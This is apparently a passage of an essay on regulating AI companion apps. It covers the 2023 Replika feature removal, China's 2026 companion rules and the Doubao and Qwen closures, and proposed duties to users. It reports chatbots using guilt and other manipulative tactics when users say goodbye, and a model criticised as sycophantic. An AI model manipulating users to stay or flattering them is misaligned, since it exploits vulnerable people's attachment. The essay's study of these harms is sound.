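Fraser and colleagues call age gates and content filters "locks and blocks". They think these are necessary and rate Australia's code as the most balanced of the approaches they compared. The paper discloses that Ciriello holds an honorary advisory role with eSafety. But a companion app can check every user's age, produce no forbidden content and still make its users dependent. The company decides how affectionate the companion is, how readily it agrees and whether it sends messages unprompted. It also profits when users stay longer, while any harm falls on users, families and public services. Fraser and colleagues compare this to pollution.

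They see more promise in measures that deal with the relationship itself, and find the most advanced examples in OpenAI's voluntary policies. OpenAI treats emotional reliance on ChatGPT as a safety problem, moves severely distressed users to less emotive models and can notify parents when a child seems to be in acute distress. But it admits that it has trouble detecting distress reliably, and outsiders cannot see how consistently it applies these policies or force it to keep them.

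Fraser and colleagues therefore propose a general duty of care. Companion companies would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in their users' best interests. Complying with a list of specific requirements would not be enough. The principle comes from existing law, which often imposes obligations on powerful parties who benefit from other people's reliance on them.

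Companies would object that they could not tell in advance what they were liable for. According to Fraser and colleagues, similar pressure turned Britain's plan for a broad online duty of care into fairly specific rules that protect companies that follow them from liability. They suggest that legal concepts such as reasonableness could limit the new duty, but they leave a full theory to later work. That is a serious gap because "best interests" could mean very different things for someone who uses a companion for ten minutes a day and someone who talks to nobody else.

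Australia's Act only partly addresses the harms Brooks describes. According to Mallesons' *Digital duty of care*, the September draft required companies to provide a safe online environment as far as "reasonably practicable", but tied this duty to listed kinds of serious harm. The amendment on emotional intimacy protects only children. An adult becoming dependent on a companion would have to show that the harm falls under another part of the law. Suing is also expensive and stressful, as Fraser and colleagues point out about the American laws, so the complaints body may matter more to most users than the right to sue.

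Brooks agrees with much of the diagnosis. His warnings about manipulation, blackmail and data monopolies all concern the power that companies gain when people confide in their products. But in his 2021 article and his interview with Becher, he does not discuss whether a company should have to act in a user's best interests, or who would decide what those are. His other views suggest he might have reservations. A company that feared lawsuits might remove romance and sex from its companions, which would bring about the prohibition he opposes. He also argues that a virtual friend can be better than nothing, which implies that a court should compare the companion with whatever companionship the user would have without it. Some lonely adults would have very little, and a company that cut them off to reduce its legal risk could leave them worse off.

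## What do companies owe users when a companion changes or closes?

Companies have already cut users off from their companions at short notice. In February 2023 Replika's companions stopped having erotic conversations, and in July 2026 the companies behind two of China's most popular chatbots closed the companions users had built on them. A government had acted shortly before each change, but the companies decided how to treat the people affected.

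### The Replika change of 2023

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company that runs Replika, to immediately stop processing Italian users' data. Tong reported for Reuters that March, in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, that the authority had cited media reports that the app gave "minors and emotionally fragile people" access to inappropriate sexual content. Luka had 20 days to meet the authority's requirements or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue.

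Within days, Luka removed erotic roleplay for users in every country, although the order concerned only Italians. The feature had been part of the paid subscription, and roughly half of Replika's users were in romantic relationships with their companions. Luka gave users no warning that their companions would stop flirting back and instead ask to change the subject.

Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver, had "married" his companion, Lily Rose, in the app. He told Tong that Lily Rose had become a shell of her former self, and that the worst part was the isolation, because he did not know how to tell anyone he was grieving. Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

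Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's chief executive, denied that the Italian order had caused the change and said she wanted to set safety and ethical standards. The timing makes her denial hard to believe, but the cause matters little for users. Luka was free to choose a gentler schedule if the order did not force the change, and even if it did, the order was no reason to rush the change for users outside Italy.

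On 24 March, Luka let anyone who had joined before 1 February return to the old version, but not newer users. Kuyda wrote that the only remedy was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* (2023) reports that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back by the next day. Butterworth switched Lily Rose back at three in the morning, but worried that the developers would forget about her and let her become obsolete.

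The Italian case led to a €5 million fine two years later, which Garante privacy, the data protection authority, announced in *AI*, a press release of 19 May 2025. The authority found that in February 2023 Luka had identified no legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no way of checking users' ages. It also found Luka's newer age checks deficient and opened a second investigation into how the company trained its model. An appeal was pending at the time. None of these findings concerned the users who had lost a partner overnight. The authority enforces data protection law, which barely covers how a company should end a relationship.

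### Brooks's question

Brooks took up that problem in his February 2023 article for The Conversation. He compared the users' grief to that of people who fall for romance scams, and said that products like Replika escape scrutiny because people take them for games. He then asked companies, users and regulators whether a company may suddenly change such a product, or whether users must accept that it could break their hearts. He did not answer the question.

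The comparison with scams is partly apt, because victims in both cases lose a relationship that felt mutual and may find that others think them foolish for grieving. But a scammer lies about who is writing, whereas Butterworth knew that Lily Rose was software. His complaint is closer to that of a customer whose supplier has withdrawn what it sold him. Replika's former head of AI, Artem Rodichev, told Tong that the company embraced sexual content once it saw that this increased subscriptions. Kuyda disputed his claim that the company had lured users with promises of sex, and said it had never promised adult content.

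Regulators in the United States overlooked companion apps because the apps counted as "general wellness" products, a category that assumes little risk to users. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues say they think that assumption is wrong. They suggest that regulators require companies whose apps create strong attachments to explain how they will prevent the harm that may follow.

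### How users reacted

Their paper offers the best evidence on what users lost. The researchers surveyed 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit, who on average felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, though not as close as to a close family member. Another 120 users imagined losing various things for good and rated out of 100 how much they would mourn each one. Replika scored 64, a favourite brand 47 and a pet 75. The users expected to mourn Replika more than a favourite app, but to be about as disappointed by losing either.

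The researchers then examined the real event through 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023, using software to classify the mood of each post. Before the change, the forums had roughly 23 or 24 positive posts a day and a similar number of negative ones. Afterwards they had 60 positive and 141 negative posts a day. The shift was much larger than any over the same weeks of 2022 or around a different Replika update, so the season and ordinary complaints about updates do not explain it. Posts containing phrases associated with mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13 to 0.65 percent of all posts.

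These figures show that the change distressed many people on the forums, but not how many of Replika's two million users it harmed. People who post about an app are probably more attached to it than most users, and upset people post more. The software also overcounted posts about serious mental health effects. When the researchers read 100 posts that seemed to concern such effects, only 34 explicitly described struggles, though 32 of those blamed changes to the companion.

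An experiment avoided relying on people who choose to post. Researchers randomly assigned 320 users of various companion apps to imagine different versions of an update. In some versions the companion turned cold and rejected the user, and in others it stayed the same. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the original. Among people whose companion turned cold, the average mourning score was 51 without this option and 39 with it, so the option reduced mourning but did not eliminate it. Among those whose companion had not changed, the score was 8 without the option and 16 with it, perhaps because the offer made people suspect a hidden change. Participants only imagined the update, and they may have misjudged how they would feel about a real one.

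A last experiment, with 302 users, tested updates that improved the app. Better language skills raised the mourning score slightly, from 14 to 21. The score rose to 40 when participants read that their companion could now love more than 600 other users at once, even though they agreed that the software had become more capable. This would complicate any law, because a company cannot tell from a list of technical changes which ones users will experience as losing someone.

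### China's rules and the July 2026 closures

China's new rules led to closures on a far larger scale. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, the rules cover services that simulate a person and offer continuous emotional interaction, but not customer service, work assistants or educational tools. Providers must not flatter users excessively, make them emotionally dependent or damage their real relationships. After two hours of continuous use, providers must remind users to watch the time. They must also assess a service's safety before launch. The rules also bar virtual partners and relatives for minors.

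China's rules do not ban companions for adults, and they encourage companies to offer companionship to the elderly. But they do not define "continuous emotional interaction" precisely, and Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* argues that this left companies to guess what it means. The largest companies interpreted it cautiously. Tencent removed custom characters from its Yuanbao assistant on 30 June. ByteDance's Doubao, which had about 345 million monthly users in March, and Alibaba's Qwen, which had about 166 million, followed in July.

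Doubao announced on 3 July that it would shut down its personalized AI agents, and it ended conversations with them on 15 July. Users could still view and export their characters' settings and chat histories until ByteDance permanently deleted them on 15 October (Ma and Zhang, *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, 2026). Qwen was harsher, announcing on 4 July that it would remove user-made characters on 10 July and that users would lose both the settings and their past conversations (ChinaTechNews, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, 2026). The government had published the final rules 96 days before they took effect, but Doubao gave its users only 12 days' notice and Qwen gave 6.

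Article 20 of the rules requires a provider that stops its service to tell users in advance or, if that is impossible, to announce the closure promptly. It sets no minimum notice period. Article 16 requires providers to let users copy and delete their chat records. If Qwen kept to its timetable, its characters disappeared five days before either article applied, although Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* dates the closure to 15 July, the day both took effect.

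ByteDance invited Doubao users to move their characters to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. Li, a 24-year-old student who had sometimes talked with a character called Scaramouche for five hours a day or more, told Sixth Tone that the company had in effect ended the relationship between them. Li rebuilt Scaramouche on other platforms, but no copy matched the original. Another user, Tang, who wrote stories with Doubao characters, tried Maoxiang and gave up because it showed advertisements and its characters easily slipped out of their roles.

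In his July 2026 newsletter, Brooks took the closures as a message from Beijing that AI is suitable for work and learning "but not for emotional interaction". That describes what the companies did better than it describes the rules, which encourage companionship for the elderly. He noted a considerable backlash from users and wrote that nobody could yet say how "interim" the interim measures would be. He did not return to his 2023 question about what companies owe the people they cut off.

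### Possible duties, applied to Replika

An obligation to protect users when a company changes or closes a companion could be called a continuity duty, although Brooks does not use the term. It could take several forms, which differ in how much they would have cost Luka in 2023 and how much they would have helped someone like Butterworth.

Notice is the simplest obligation. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that AI companies should not shut off models without warning, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. China already requires notice under Article 20, but that rule might not have helped Butterworth, because it applies when a provider stops its service, and Replika kept running. A useful rule would also have to cover major changes to a companion's personality. Notice costs little money. Its main drawback is that a feature stays available during the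 notice period, which is a problem if children are using it. Luka had no age checks when the Italian order arrived, so it would have had to build some before it could limit erotic roleplay to adults.

Users demanded refunds. De Freitas and colleagues counted 3 posts mentioning refunds before the change and 321 after it. Replika had 250,000 paying subscribers. If all of them had $70 annual plans with half the year left on average, refunding the unused months would have cost Luka about $9 million. Refunds would not comfort many grieving users, and non-paying users, some of whom also reported changes in their companions' personalities, would get nothing. But a company that expects to pay refunds has a reason to plan changes more carefully.

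Users could be given a right to export their chats and the companion's persona. China's Article 16 supports this, at least for the chats. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who researches AI companionship, goes further. She told Sixth Tone that platforms should give users ways to mourn, save memories and move characters elsewhere. An export button is cheap to build, but it creates another copy of a user's confessions that someone could steal. It also saves less than users hope for. Lily Rose's manner came from Luka's model as well as from her settings and history, and Luka would be unlikely to give its model to competitors. Li's experience with the copies of Scaramouche suggests that users can notice the difference.

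A wind-down period would let users keep talking for a while after the announcement. Doubao's three months do not count as one, because after 15 July users could only save their data. *Alignment Is Not Enough*, a 2026 paper on moral standing in relationships between humans and AI, comes close to proposing such a period. It says its framework would have required Luka to support users through the transition before altering any companion's personality, and would have limited such changes without their consent. A company offering a wind-down period would have to pay for servers and staff who can help distressed users. Nobody knows whether a slow ending hurts less than a sudden one, since De Freitas and colleagues tested only the option to go back.

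That option is the most demanding duty. De Freitas and colleagues advise managers to consider keeping a history of versions, as Luka did under pressure, but think it better still to avoid changes that make a companion seem like someone else. Their experiment suggests that an old version eases the loss, but the company has to maintain and secure an ageing model for what may be a small group. The low uptake at Replika is weak evidence that the group is small, because Kuyda gave the figure only a day after her announcement. OpenAI faced a similar problem with GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that it brought back once after users protested. By early 2026 only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune, though that could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

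On this evidence, it is reasonable for the law to require any companion company, at a minimum, to give users notice and let them export their data. A permanent duty to preserve old versions looks too expensive and too rigid, though a company could choose to preserve them.

### Harmful products and the freedom to leave

Some companions should change. Critics said GPT-4o was so agreeable it verged on sycophancy, and a model that agrees with everything can be dangerous for someone with delusions. A duty to preserve it would also preserve that fault. Article 24 of China's rules deals with part of this problem by requiring providers to restrict or stop a service that presents major security risks. A similar exception could let companies stop running a companion while still requiring them to explain what happened and let users save their chats. But companies would be tempted to describe any unpopular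 change as a safety measure, as Kuyda did, so a regulator would need to see the evidence.

Keeping a companion available can also prolong dependence. One Doubao user, surnamed Chen, had modelled a character on an ex-boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She told Sixth Tone that the chatting had become an addiction and made her cling to the past. But she did not let go when Doubao suddenly closed the character. She moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for a new version on another platform. A longer wind-down might have helped her prepare for the end, or it might only have prolonged her dependence.

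Clare Huntington, a law professor at Columbia, argues that a companion is a new kind of relationship and that lawmakers should borrow principles from family law, without treating chatbots as spouses. In *AI Companions and the Lessons of Family Law*, she points out that the law has never treated relationships as purely private. The state supports good ones and intervenes in abusive ones, often by correcting an imbalance of power. With companions, the powerful party is the company. People feel they are in a relationship with a chatbot, she says in Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, "but they're actually in a relationship with a tech company".

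She suggests that regulators test, among other things, whether users can detach. The same Columbia article describes a 2025 study in which De Freitas's team examined 1,200 messages that chatbots sent when users said goodbye. More than a third used manipulative tactics, such as guilt or the promise of a secret, and people who received such messages stayed longer. China's Article 19 prohibits providers from obstructing users who want to leave. A similar prohibition should apply during any wind-down, when a companion's pleas not to be shut down could persuade many users to subscribe to the company's replacement app.

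By Huntington's test, a good continuity duty should limit how a company leaves its users without making it harder for them to leave. Letting users export their memories passes, because they can then take those memories elsewhere, and so does refunding unused months. A promise to preserve a companion only for people who keep paying would be more doubtful, because users who wanted to stop would know they would lose the companion for good. Divorce law offers a parallel, though this goes beyond Huntington's own argument. It lets either spouse leave but regulates what they owe each other when they do.

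None of this helps much when the company has run out of money. A bankrupt firm cannot pay for servers, counsellors or refunds, and fining it takes money from its other creditors, so any protection has to be in place beforehand. A law could require companies to let users export their data at all times, as China's does for chat records, and stop anyone who buys the failed business from using the conversations without users' consent. Lawmakers could also make each company set aside enough money to run its companions for a few final weeks, though a small start-up might not survive that expense as easily as ByteDance would.
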